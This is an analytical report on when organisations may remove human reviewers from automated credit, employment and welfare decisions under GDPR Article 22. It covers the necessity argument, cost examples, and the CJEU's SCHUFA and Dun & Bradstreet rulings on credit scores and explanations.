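# When necessity justifies removing human decision-makers from automated credit, employment and welfare decisions

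## How automated decisions about people are made, and where a human can stand in them

Automated decision-making uses software to decide whether to lend to people, hire them, keep them on a platform or pay them a benefit. In some organisations, a member of staff considers each case before a decision takes effect. In others, the software's output takes effect automatically, and an applicant can be refused within seconds. European data protection law restricts decisions made without this human review. Organisations that want to make them often argue that they have no choice because a legitimate purpose, such as fast credit or fraud control, cannot be served any other way. They conclude that no person need review the results.

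The necessity argument is hard to assess in the abstract because "human review" refers to several quite different jobs. A single loan application shows where those jobs occur in the decision process.

### From application to outcome

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of 10,000 euros. The bank first takes her income, rent and job from the form, and gets her debts and payment history from a credit agency. In *Minding the machine*, an early legal analysis of automated profiling, Bygrave (2000) expected organisations to rely more and more on records that third parties already held, to the point where they could make a decision without any specific input from the person affected.

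The data then go into a model. Before she applied, analysts at the bank or the agency fitted it to the records of earlier borrowers to find characteristics associated with repayment or default. Bygrave calls this step profile generation and separates it from profile application, in which an organisation treats a particular person in light of the pattern. Here, profile application produces a score, such as an estimated 91 per cent chance that she will repay.

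To turn a score into a decision, the bank also needs a threshold, which its managers have set at 93 per cent. The software compares the two numbers and sends the applicant a refusal. Rijo (2026) describes much the same process in *Explaining automated decision-making*, in which a model turns data into a score and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. The threshold is the part outsiders most easily overlook. It reflects how much risk the bank is willing to accept, and the managers could change it at any time without changing the model.

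People picked the data for this chain, defined what counts as default and chose the cut-off. Bygrave rejects the argument that, since humans wrote the program, no decision is ever wholly automated. Accepting it would leave legal limits on automated decisions with nothing to apply to. That seems right, because human work on the design determines how the bank treats applicants in general but doesn't show whether anyone weighed this woman's application.

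The steps of a decision can also be split between organisations. If an agency computes the score and a bank applies the threshold, it is not obvious which of them made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this question for credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling.

### Which decisions are consequential

A consequential decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Legal effects, which alter or determine someone's rights or duties, are fairly clear, but similarly serious effects are harder to define. Bygrave argues that the person's own sense of injury is relevant but not decisive, and that an adverse effect may still be too trivial to qualify. The European Commission took the view in 1992 that mailing a commercial brochure to people selected by computer did not qualify. A decision can also be serious without changing a person's situation.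 If an employer runs psychometric tests and then hires none of the candidates, Bygrave would still count the effect on them as significant.

The SCHUFA ruling provides an example from credit. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, supplied a negative score, according to the lawyers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Grace Corby in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

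In paid work, the ride-hailing company Uber used systems that automatically suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were closed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed against the fine.

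The standard example from welfare is the refusal of a social benefit, which Rijo lists among decisions with a legal effect. An agency's software might compare a pension claimant's recorded income and assets with a statutory limit and reject the claim. Bygrave used nearly this example in 2000 and found it difficult, because the European rule of the time covered only processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, such as reliability or conduct, and a sum of money is little evidence of character. He still thought there were solid grounds for including the pension decision. The present rule does not contain that condition.

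### Five positions for a person

The bank can place a member of staff in several positions between the score and the outcome, or after the outcome. It can also leave staff out entirely.

| Position | What the person does | Effect on this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Decides, with the score as advice | Reads the application, treats the score as one piece of evidence and reaches a conclusion | Determines the outcome |
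| Approves each output (prior review) | Receives the proposed refusal and confirms or changes it before it takes effect | Can prevent a wrong refusal |
| Monitors totals | Watches refusal rates, default rates and complaints, and opens no individual file | None, though later applicants may benefit |
| Reviews on request | Reopens the file after the refusal, if the applicant asks | Can reverse a refusal that has already taken effect |
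| Absent | Nothing | None |

A bank that uses any of the first four can truthfully say that it keeps "a human in the loop", so an applicant learns very little from the phrase. Monitoring may reveal that the model turns away too many self-employed people, but it will not help a woman whose payment history contains somebody else's debt. Review on request might help her, provided she can manage without the money in the meantime and learns that she can ask for a review.

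An officer who makes a decision using a score as advice and one who approves a system's output can look identical from outside. But the first starts from the file, while the second starts from a proposed answer, and departing from a proposed answer takes some effort. Such a departure, right or wrong, is called an override. In 1992, the Commission warned that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight.

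A review is nominal when the reviewer has no real influence on the outcome. Practitioners call this rubber-stamping, and it does not free a bank from the legal restrictions. On Bygrave's reading, a decision is still solely automated if nobody actively assessed the result before it became a decision, even if it goes out under an official's name. Rijo notes that the European data protection authorities took the same view in their 2017 guidelines, which ask for more than "a token review". In the rest of this report, a solely automated decision means a consequential decision that an organisation reaches without a person meaningfully weighing the outcome, even if its organisation chart includes a reviewer.

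A bank can also use human review in some cases and not others. In 1992, the Commission suggested that a bank might approve loans on an automatic assessment alone, but that after a negative score it should protect the applicant, for example by deferring its answer until staff had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This amounts to requiring prior human review only for refusals. The Dutch regulator asked for something similar in the Uber case. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the deactivations first, as reported in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

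### Wrongful refusal and wrongful grant

The Commission's uneven treatment of refusals and grants makes sense because the two decisions can lead to different errors. A lender makes a wrongful refusal when it turns away someone who would have repaid, and a wrongful grant when it lends to someone who then defaults. The same two types of error occur in other fields. A platform may deactivate an honest driver or keep a fraudulent one, and a welfare agency may reject a claimant who is entitled to payment under the statute or pay one who is not.

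Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants mainly harm different people. When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant bears most of the harm, and the lender loses only the profit on that loan. A wrongly granted loan hurts the lender first, but it also leaves the borrower with a debt they cannot repay. The contrast is sharper in welfare, because a wrongly rejected claimant may go without rent or food, while the cost of a wrongful payment is spread over all taxpayers. A wrongful payment can also hurt the claimant if the agency later demands the money back.

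Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants would default, that each default costs the lender 5,000 euros, and that each good customer it turns away costs it 500 euros in lost profit. The calculation below uses invented but plausible results for two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 150 | 250 |
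| Wrongful refusals | 90 | 170 |
| Wrongful grants | 40 | 20 |
| All wrong decisions | 130 | 190 |
| Cost of errors to the lender | €245,000 | €185,000 |

The higher threshold saves the lender 60,000 euros but produces 60 more wrong decisions. Eighty more people who would have repaid go without a loan. The model is the same in both columns, and no one has behaved dishonestly. So when a lender reports that its system performs well, it matters whether the lender is measuring the number of wrong decisions or how much money they cost it.

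The lender also discovers every wrongful grant when the borrower defaults, but it usually cannot detect a wrongful refusal because it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. A person who reviews proposed refusals sees the cases where these undetected errors occur, but cannot stop the software's wrongful grants and may add to them by approving someone the software had correctly refused.

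Some errors fit neither description. Bygrave imagines an applicant who is content with an automated loan offer, unaware that the program ignored details of their life that would have justified a larger loan on better terms. With no refusal to complain about, the applicant will probably never ask for a review.

### The rule in Article 22

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. According to Rijo, the data protection authorities read this as a prohibition, although the word "right" suggests something that a person has to invoke. Under that reading, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and is therefore responsible for the decision)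 has to comply whether or not anyone objects.

There are three exceptions. A controller may make a solely automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person (the contract exception, in which a great deal hangs on the word "necessary");
- EU or national law authorises it, and that law also lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

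Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must still offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. A bank that proves necessity under the contract exception may therefore decide without prior human review, but it still needs someone who will step in when a customer asks. Article 22(3) does not cover decisions authorised by statute. The statute itself sets the safeguards for those decisions, and the GDPR does not require them to include human intervention. Article 22(4) tightens all three exceptions for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

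The idea predates the GDPR by almost four decades. In France, *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978) barred courts from basing a decision involving an appraisal of human conduct on any automatic profile of the person. It let government bodies and private organisations use one, but not as the sole basis for such a decision. Later European law dropped this distinction. The Act also entitled people to know and dispute the data and logic behind results used against them.

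Few countries copied France until the European Community adopted Directive 95/46/EC in 1995, which included a similar right in Article 15. The Commission said in 1990 that its first draft was meant to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions about them, which they could not do if institutions judged them by their "data shadow" alone. National versions varied. Bygrave notes that Norway left it to individuals to object to such decisions, while Belgium prohibited them.

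The directive's exception for contracts was also looser than the present one. It covered decisions taken while entering into or carrying out a contract, if the organisation either granted the person's request or had suitable safeguards in place, such as a chance to put one's point of view. Nobody had to show that automation was necessary. The GDPR added that test and an exception for consent, and made human intervention an explicit minimum safeguard.

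The wording of Article 22 may still change. The Commission proposed amending it as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states' compromise text had dropped the amendment. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that the European Parliament should have its own in February, so the 2016 wording still applies. The UK no longer follows that wording. Since 5 February 2026, Rijo writes, UK law has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data.

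Within the EU, a controller that pleads necessity is using a term from the legislation, but usually to justify more than the legislation allows. A bank may be right that it cannot score a million applications by hand, but this does not show that an officer could not read a refusal before it goes out or reopen it afterwards. What must be true before the need for automation justifies having no human reviewer?

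## The necessity argument, premise by premise

When lenders, employers and welfare agencies call automation "necessary", they may mean that people could not make the decisions in the time available, that paying people to make them would cost too much, or that people would make them badly. A controller needs separate evidence for each of these claims it makes.

### What organisations mean by "necessary"

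One claim is that people could not do the work at all, because there is too much of it or because the answer is needed too quickly. UK Finance and AFME, two trade bodies for financial firms, told the EU's data protection authorities in their *Response to draft Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that the industry processes billions of transactions a year and that it is "not possible" to screen them for fraud without automated decisions. ACCIS, an association of credit reporting agencies, warned in its *Response to the proposal for a General Data Protection Regulation* (2015) that shops could no longer arrange credit at the point of sale if a person had to assess every decision based on automated profiling. To support a claim like this, a controller has to say how many decisions a person would review, how long each would take, and what happens if the answer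 arrives late.

A second claim is about cost. IFC (2020), the World Bank Group's arm for private business, describes how the Chinese online lender MYbank uses algorithms to assess small firms quickly and cheaply. Borrowers apply in three minutes and get approval in one second, with no human involved. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) lists cutting costs among the reasons government agencies adopt such systems. The evidence needed for this claim is how much it costs to review one case and what the organisation would give up to pay for it.

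Organisations also argue that people decide less accurately than software. The European Banking Federation (2017) wrote that human decisions "are often biased" and that automation can therefore make decisions fairer and more accurate. To test this, a bank would need to compare officers' and software's decisions on the same files with what borrowers later did. That is hard when the bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. If a model is more accurate than an officer working alone, the bank has a reason to use the model, but whether to remove the reviewer depends on how the model alone compares with the model plus a reviewer. Researchers have tested this in experiments.

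Consistency is a separate argument for automation. UK Finance and AFME said that automated decisions help firms treat customers alike and avoid unfair results from human error or bias. A lender could measure inconsistency by giving the same files to several officers and counting how often they disagree. This would not show that the software gets more cases right, because a model that misreads the income of every self-employed applicant is also consistent. In welfare offices, the public expects caseworkers to apply the same rules to everyone and also to respond to individual circumstances, and Green points out that these aims conflict. An agency that defends automation on grounds of consistency therefore has to explain why uniform treatment matters more than responding to individual circumstances for the decision in question.

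Some agencies make conflicting claims about their algorithms. The Austrian Public Employment Service uses one to help decide what support jobseekers get. Green reports that the agency praises the tool for its objectivity and precision, but responds to public concern by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff must review. Staff who are too unreliable to decide are not much of a safeguard as reviewers. If they do catch the algorithm's mistakes, the agency already has a workable arrangement with people in it.

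The last claim is that everyone must automate because competitors do. Jiang Hao of MYbank holds the view stated in the title of The Asian Banker's *The adoption of AI in banking is irreversible*. China Daily (2019) reported that 50 Chinese financial institutions were already using such technologies, about a year after MYbank opened its system to other banks. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, a joint committee of German banking associations, cited EU competitiveness in its *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag für eine „Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung“* (2026) as a reason to support the Commission's planned changes to digital law as a whole. It also backed the package's looser rule on automated decisions.

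A lender making this claim needs evidence that customers leave when an answer takes longer. Even that evidence would show only what happens to a lender that acts alone. If the law makes every lender review refusals, no lender loses customers to a rival that skips the step. Moving abroad would not help a rival much, since the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

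### The four premises

Any of these claims can support the same argument against having a reviewer. The argument's four premises closely match the proportionality test, which European courts use to decide whether a public authority may restrict a right.

| Premise | What the controller has to show | Step in the proportionality test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The purpose is legitimate | Legitimate aim |
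| Contribution | Automation serves that purpose | Suitability |
| No alternative | No arrangement with more human involvement serves it well enough | Necessity |
| Balance | The gain outweighs the loss to people who get a wrong decision | Balancing |

In 2010, the Court of Justice applied the necessity test to EU rules that required member states to publish the name of every person who received certain farm subsidies, with the amount. The Court accepted that taxpayers had an interest in knowing where the money went and that publication served it. But it struck the rules down for individual recipients because the EU institutions had not properly considered publishing less, for example by leaving out small or occasional payments. The test is not quite the same for a private lender, whose duty comes from the word "necessary" in Article 22, but a lender can fail to consider alternatives in the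 same way.

Few people object to fast credit, fraud control or prompt benefits, so the purpose is seldom in dispute, but how a controller words it matters a great deal. A loan officer can help a bank lend to people who will repay, but not if the bank defines its purpose as approving loans in one second without human involvement, because that definition excludes people. European regulators have long been wary of controllers defining their purposes this way. In a 2014 opinion that UK Finance and AFME quote, they wrote that processing does not count as necessary for a contract if it is "unilaterally imposed on the data subject by the controller".

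The premise about automation's contribution deserves more attention than it usually gets, particularly in welfare, where Green cites algorithms with high error rates. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it in high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to show that the algorithm had passed rigorous tests and that the decision was suited to it. Green thinks software can reasonably apply fixed rules or make a pure prediction, but should not decide cases that require weighing a prediction against other considerations. He accepts that a trustworthy algorithm may run with little or no human involvement when a decision needs little discretion, and warns that too much involvement could make the decisions worse.

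The argument usually has a gap at the no-alternative premise. A controller shows that people could not make all the first decisions, but not that they would be unable to read the refusals or reopen disputed files. Industry bodies have themselves supported some later review. ACCIS opposed compulsory human assessment of every decision, but in the same paper it supported letting consumers request one if they felt unfairly treated or believed the data were wrong. UK Finance and AFME also wanted people to be able to have their cases re-examined. A lender that uses the volume claim to justify having no reviewer at all goes further than its trade bodies did.

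UK Finance and AFME's argument about the contract exception has a different gap. Lenders often rely on this exception, according to *Schufa case*, a note by the law firm TLT. UK Finance and AFME argued that the decision "absolutely is necessary" because a lender cannot make a loan without deciding whether to. That is true, but it would also be true if a clerk decided. They had already conceded that a lender could in principle use other processing, "even if inefficient or less effective". If the need for some decision were enough, the exception would cover every contract, since someone always has to decide whether to sign.

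How hard the no-alternative premise is to prove depends on what counts as an alternative. On a strict reading of the necessity step, a less restrictive measure counts only if it works equally well. A refusal that an officer reads first will always arrive later than one the software sends at once, so a lender that wants instant answers could easily prove the premise, and the dispute would then be about whether the gains outweigh the losses. It seems more sensible to ask whether the alternative works well enough, because on the strict reading even a one-minute delay would rule out a reviewer.

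The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would remove the premise for contracts. EDRi (2026) objected that the change lets controllers treat automation as necessary even where a person could make the same decision. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft welcomed it as a clarification. The member states' text omits the amendment. If the Commission's wording became law, however, a bank relying on the contract exception would no longer have to explain why an officer could not have made the decision.

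### A million loan applications

Suppose a lender receives 1,000,000 loan applications a year, and an officer needs 15 minutes to review one. Reviewing them all would take 250,000 hours. A full-time officer works about 1,650 hours a year, so the lender would need about 150 officers. The table compares this with two narrower arrangements, assuming that the software refuses 20 per cent of applicants, one in ten of those refused asks for a review, and each officer costs 60,000 euros a year.

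| Whose file an officer reviews | Files a year | Hours | Full-time staff | Cost a year | Cost per application received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every applicant | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | about 150 | €9.1 million | €9.10 |
| Everyone the software refuses | 200,000 | 50,000 | about 30 | €1.8 million | €1.80 |
| Refused applicants who ask | 20,000 | 5,000 | about 3 | €180,000 | €0.18 |

A lender of this size can hire three or thirty people, and probably 150. Its claim about volume is really about cost, so it should state what a review costs and how much good it would do.

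The figures depend heavily on the assumption of 15 minutes per file. A disputed file may well take an hour, in which case the lender needs about 12 people to deal with requests and about 120 to read every refusal. Applications also arrive unevenly, so a team large enough on average will still have queues in busy months. These problems make review more expensive but not impossible.

The cost claim also depends on the size of the loan, and is much stronger for very small loans than for ordinary bank credit. Each 15-minute review costs about nine euros, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of a 10,000-euro loan. MYbank's smallest customers borrow an average of 4,500 yuan, or about 635 dollars, according to The Asian Banker. At European wages, the same review would cost well over one per cent of such a loan, a serious expense for a lender whose default rate IFC puts at one per cent.

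Offering reviews only on request is cheap largely because 180,000 of the refused applicants never ask for one. Green argues that many people lack the means or knowledge to use a right to request review. A low number of requests is therefore poor evidence that the refusals were correct.

### Harder cases

The claim about speed is sometimes true. When a customer pays by card, the bank's software has milliseconds to decide whether the payment looks fraudulent, which is too little time for a person to review it. But most of the harm from a wrong block comes later, if the customer cannot get it lifted, and by then a person has time to act. Suppose a bank handles 500 million payments a year and blocks 0.2 per cent of them, or one million. If one in twenty of those customers phones the bank and each call takes ten minutes, the bank needs about five full-time staff to answer them. It can reduce that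 number by texting customers to ask whether the payment was theirs.

VÖB (2025), which represents Germany's public banks, distinguishes operational tasks such as fraud detection from decisions that have a direct legal effect on individuals. It wants the EU's AI Act to keep fraud prevention tools off its list of high-risk uses and to keep creditworthiness assessments by real AI models on it. The distinction is reasonable when a fraud alert blocks a single purchase, which may be too minor to count as a consequential decision. It is much weaker when the same alert leads the bank to freeze an account that holds someone's wages. A freeze can last for days, so the need to respond in milliseconds cannot justify leaving a person out of that decision.

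UK Finance and AFME list automated screening of job candidates alongside payment blocks. Financial firms check candidates for regulated jobs against government records of certain offences, and may reject them automatically. The law requires these checks, but hiring takes weeks and few candidates will match a record, so a member of staff could confirm that the record belongs to the right person before the firm rejects anyone.

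Emergency benefits are a harder case than either. Imagine that a government closes most workplaces during an epidemic and promises income support within ten working days. Five million people apply. If caseworkers spent 15 minutes reviewing each claim before it was decided, the reviews would take 1.25 million hours, or about 16,700 caseworkers working full time for all ten days. The agency could not recruit and train them in time, and a claimant who cannot buy food is worse off with a careful decision in three months than with a quick one now.

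So the agency has a strong case for automating the payments but a weaker one for automating the refusals. If the software refused 10 per cent of claims, it would turn down 500,000 people, including some who are entitled to the money and desperate for it. The agency could instead pay all 500,000 a small first instalment and review their claims afterwards, which about 300 caseworkers could do in three months. Some people would receive money they were not entitled to, though keeping the instalment small would limit the loss. The agency would have to decide in advance whether to ask for the money back, since a sudden demand for repayment can do as much harm as a refusal.

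The remaining case is a lender that grants loans automatically and has an officer review every proposed refusal, as the Commission suggested in 1992. Most applicants still get an instant answer. The European Banking Federation has argued that Article 22 does not restrict decisions with a positive effect. If that is right, the lender needs no exception for its automatic approvals and only has to justify any refusals it makes without human review.

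A lender may still resist this arrangement for financial reasons. On the earlier figures, it loses 5,000 euros on each default and 500 euros on each good customer it turns away. If a reviewer approves ten people the software would have refused, and seven of them repay, wrongful refusals fall by seven and wrongful grants rise by three, so there are four fewer wrong decisions overall. But the lender gains 3,500 euros from the seven who repay and loses 15,000 on the other three, before paying the reviewer. To break even, the lender would need the reviewer to be right in ten out of every eleven such cases.

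The lender has a reason beyond profit to avoid defaults, because the three people who default also end up with debts they cannot repay. But its accounts are not enough to determine whether the review is worthwhile. The 500 euros they record for an applicant's lost opportunity is the lender's lost profit, which has little to do with what the loan was worth to the applicant.

### The case against spending money on review

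Supporters of full automation can reply that delay and inconsistency hurt applicants too. A Singapore Management University case study reports that traditional Chinese lenders typically rejected 80 per cent of loan requests from small and medium-sized firms and took at least 30 days to process them. MYbank's approval rate quickly rose to four times that of traditional lenders. The Asian Banker reports that about 80 per cent of MYbank's customers had previously been unable to get a loan. A month's wait, which nobody records as an error, can amount to a refusal for a shopkeeper who needs stock before a holiday.

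This is good evidence for automating the first decision but weaker evidence for having no reviewer, because MYbank differed from the older banks in much more than the lack of a reviewer. According to IFC, it judged most borrowers on data from Alibaba's financial services, including the payment system Alipay, and did not rely on credit history or collateral, which many small firms lack. The comparison does not suggest that customers would have lost these benefits if an officer had reviewed the refusals.

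Inconsistency is a harder problem because human review can reintroduce it. An automated system may refuse two applicants with identical files, and one may then get a loan because a more generous officer reviewed the case. The lender can reduce this inconsistency, at additional cost, by giving officers written criteria and having a second officer check a sample of their work. It cannot eliminate the inconsistency without removing the discretion that makes a reviewer useful.

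An organisation that pays for reviewers has less money to spend on other things. Suppose a welfare agency reviews 200,000 refusals a year at a cost of 1.8 million euros, as in the loan example. The same sum would pay a benefit of 500 euros a month to 300 people for a year, or fund 30 caseworkers to help claimants fill in their forms correctly. If reviewers correct one refusal in a hundred, each correction costs about 900 euros, which looks cheap when the claimant would otherwise lose their income. If they correct one in a thousand, each costs about 9,000 euros, and the agency might well help more people by spending the money differently. Any errors that the reviewers introduce raise these costs further.

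An agency could reasonably use numbers like these to justify full automation, but it has to know how many refusals its reviewers would correct. An agency that has never employed reviewers can estimate this by having an officer examine a random sample of 4,000 refusals, which would take about 1,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

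## When a credit score counts as the decision: the SCHUFA ruling

An organisation needs an Article 22 exception only if it makes a solely automated decision. Credit agencies used to say that they made no decisions, because they supplied a score and the bank decided what to do with it. The bank usually could not explain the score, because another company had calculated it. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the score can itself be a solely automated decision.

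### A refused loan and a request for data

SCHUFA sells businesses information about how likely consumers are to pay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did. After a lender refused OQ a loan, she asked SCHUFA to give her the personal data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong, according to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

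SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but would not say which items it had used or how it had weighted them, claiming these were trade secrets. It added that it only passed information to its business partners, who made the decisions. In conference slides, Blasek (2025) depicted the result as a loop in which the bank gives the applicant no information about the score, and the agency gives only general information because it claims to have made no automated decision of its own.

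OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, finding no proof that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU in October 2021 whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the agency sends the score to a lender that "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. SCHUFA argued that the CJEU should not answer, partly because SCHUFA had since erased the disputed score, but the Court took the case.

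### How the Court reached its answer

In paragraph 43, the Court split Article 22(1) into three conditions: a decision, solely automated processing, and legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". In paragraphs 44 to 46, the Court read the word broadly, concluding that it can cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It relied on recital 71, a passage in the regulation's preamble under which a decision "may include a measure". This part of the reasoning is fairly thin, because the recital's own credit example is the automatic refusal of an online application, and lenders, not scoring agencies, normally refuse applications.

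The Court dealt with the second condition in one paragraph (47). Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the calculation as automated. The Court therefore looked at how the agency produced the score, not at human involvement at the bank. If a loan officer signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score, the agency may still have made a solely automated decision.

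The argument depends mostly on the third condition. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, a low score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The CJEU accepted this finding in paragraph 48 without examining how German banks behave, and concluded in paragraphs 49 and 50 that such a score affects the person significantly. Establishing a score is itself a decision where the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

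The Court then considered a narrower reading, in which the score is only a preparatory step and the bank alone decides. It warned that companies could then get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them (paragraph 61). Applicants would also lose their right to an explanation, because the agency would not owe them one, having made no decision, and the bank generally would not have the information (paragraph 63).

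In paragraph 52, the Court confirmed the data protection authorities' reading of Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An agency whose scores count as decisions therefore needs a valid exception before it calculates them.

The Court also added a safeguard that the wording of Article 22 does not contain. In paragraph 66, it held that a statute authorising automated decisions must at least give people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. A legislature that permits full automation therefore cannot rule out human review on request.

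### Three lenders

Other courts have to apply the words "draws strongly" because they appear in the Court's formal answer, but the Court did not set a percentage. Refusal "in almost all cases" and a "determining role" are not quite the same, and a lender might fit one description but not the other. The language of the case was German, and the German wording sounds slightly more demanding than the English. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, quotes that wording, under which the score must have "maßgeblich geleitet" (decisively guided) the lender.

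Suppose that three lenders each receive 1,000 applications from people with low SCHUFA scores.

One lender refuses 980 of its 1,000 applicants with low scores. At 98 per cent, that clearly fits "almost all cases", so the only remaining question is whether the score caused the refusals. People with low scores often have low incomes or heavy debts too, and the lender might have refused them anyway. A court could compare these applicants with 1,000 others who have similar incomes and debts but good scores. If the lender refuses 100 of the second group, the score accounts for about 880 of the 980 refusals, and SCHUFA's calculation clearly counts as a decision.

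Another lender refuses 700 of 1,000 low scorers. This 70 per cent refusal rate alone does not show whether the score plays a determining role. If the lender refuses only 100 of 1,000 similar applicants with good scores, the score accounts for about 600 of the 700 refusals, and it would be odd to deny that it plays a determining role. If the lender refuses 650 of the similar applicants, the score accounts for only about 50 refusals, and the lender is mostly reacting to income and debt.

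The 300 approvals may also show that loan officers read the files and sometimes disagree with the score. That would help the lender argue that people make its decisions. It would help SCHUFA less, because the officers may still rely heavily on the score in the cases they refuse.

The last lender uses the SCHUFA score as one input of ten. If each input is worth up to 10 points and an applicant needs 60 to pass, a bad SCHUFA score lowers the total by at most 10 points. That can still change the outcome in a close case, since an applicant with 55 points and none from the SCHUFA score would have passed with full marks on it. But a better result on another input might have had the same effect, so it is hard to say that this lender draws strongly on the score.

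The answer changes if the weights are unequal. Suppose the SCHUFA score is worth 60 of the 100 points and the other nine inputs share the remaining 40. An applicant who gets no points for the score then fails regardless of the other inputs. A lender may truthfully describe the score as "one factor among ten", but a court also needs to know how much weight it carries.

If the lender with equal weights refuses someone and no person considers the file, the refusal is the lender's own solely automated decision, and Article 22 still applies to it. But the applicant is partly back in the position the Court wanted to prevent, because the lender can explain its own points system but probably not the SCHUFA score used in it.

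All three examples look at a lender's general practice. In his independent opinion to the Court, Advocate General Pikamäe had proposed wording that also referred to general practice. In the passage Cloisters quotes, the lender draws strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". The Court left those words out of its answer, which makes it easier to argue that a court should look at what happened to a particular applicant. National courts have since done so.

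### What the Court left open

The CJEU interprets EU law, but according to its press release the national court decides the underlying dispute, and the interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. The ruling therefore established that a score can be a decision and that an agency then needs an exception, but not that every SCHUFA score is a decision or that SCHUFA had scored OQ unlawfully. The Wiesbaden court still had to determine whether German law authorised the scoring, which it seriously doubted.

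Some critics found the reasoning strange. A 2023 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, argued that it is clearer that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically than that a score is a decision. It noted that the Court's conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. If SCHUFA sends two lenders the same score, calculated the same way, and one follows it almost blindly while the other barely looks at it, SCHUFA has made a decision in the first case but not in the second. SCHUFA may not know how each lender will use the score when it sends it, yet it needs an exception by then.

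This problem is real for agencies, but smaller than it looks. An agency sells scores for businesses to use in deciding about contracts, and it can ask them how they use the scores. It could require an answer before supplying them, or refuse to supply lenders that turn people down on the score alone. The agency is also the only company involved that knows how it calculated the score. If the law placed the whole duty on the lender, the lender would have to explain a score without knowing how it was calculated.

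However, the gap in protection does not fully justify the Court's solution. Applicants got no explanation because lenders lacked the information, and a legislature could have solved that by requiring agencies to give lenders what they need to answer applicants. By classifying the score as a decision, the Court also made the prohibition and the right to human intervention apply to it. Human intervention at an agency is of limited use to applicants, because a SCHUFA employee can remove somebody else's debt from an applicant's file and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan.

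The lender also has duties. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, Boardman writes that the obligation to comply with Article 22 falls on the agency "rather than just on the lender". An applicant may therefore need the agency to review the score and the lender to review the refusal.

### What a scoring company has to explain

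Once a score counts as a decision, the person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

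The agency told CK that it had given socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score showing that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, declined to do so. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

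The CJEU instead held in paragraph 58 that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. An agency cannot refuse to explain because its model is complex. In CK's case, the agency also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the favourable result it had sent her.

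In paragraph 62, the Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be a sufficient explanation. The loan applicant from the first section scored 91 per cent against a threshold of 93. The agency might tell her that without one unpaid bill from 2024 her score would have been 95. If the bill belongs to someone else, she would then know to contest it. But the agency could not tell her that 95 would have been enough, since the bank sets the threshold.

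The Court linked this right to human review. In paragraphs 55 and 56, it reasoned that people cannot properly express a view or contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The reviewer needs those reasons too, because a bank employee who reopens a file without knowing why the score was low can do little except check the arithmetic or accept the score.

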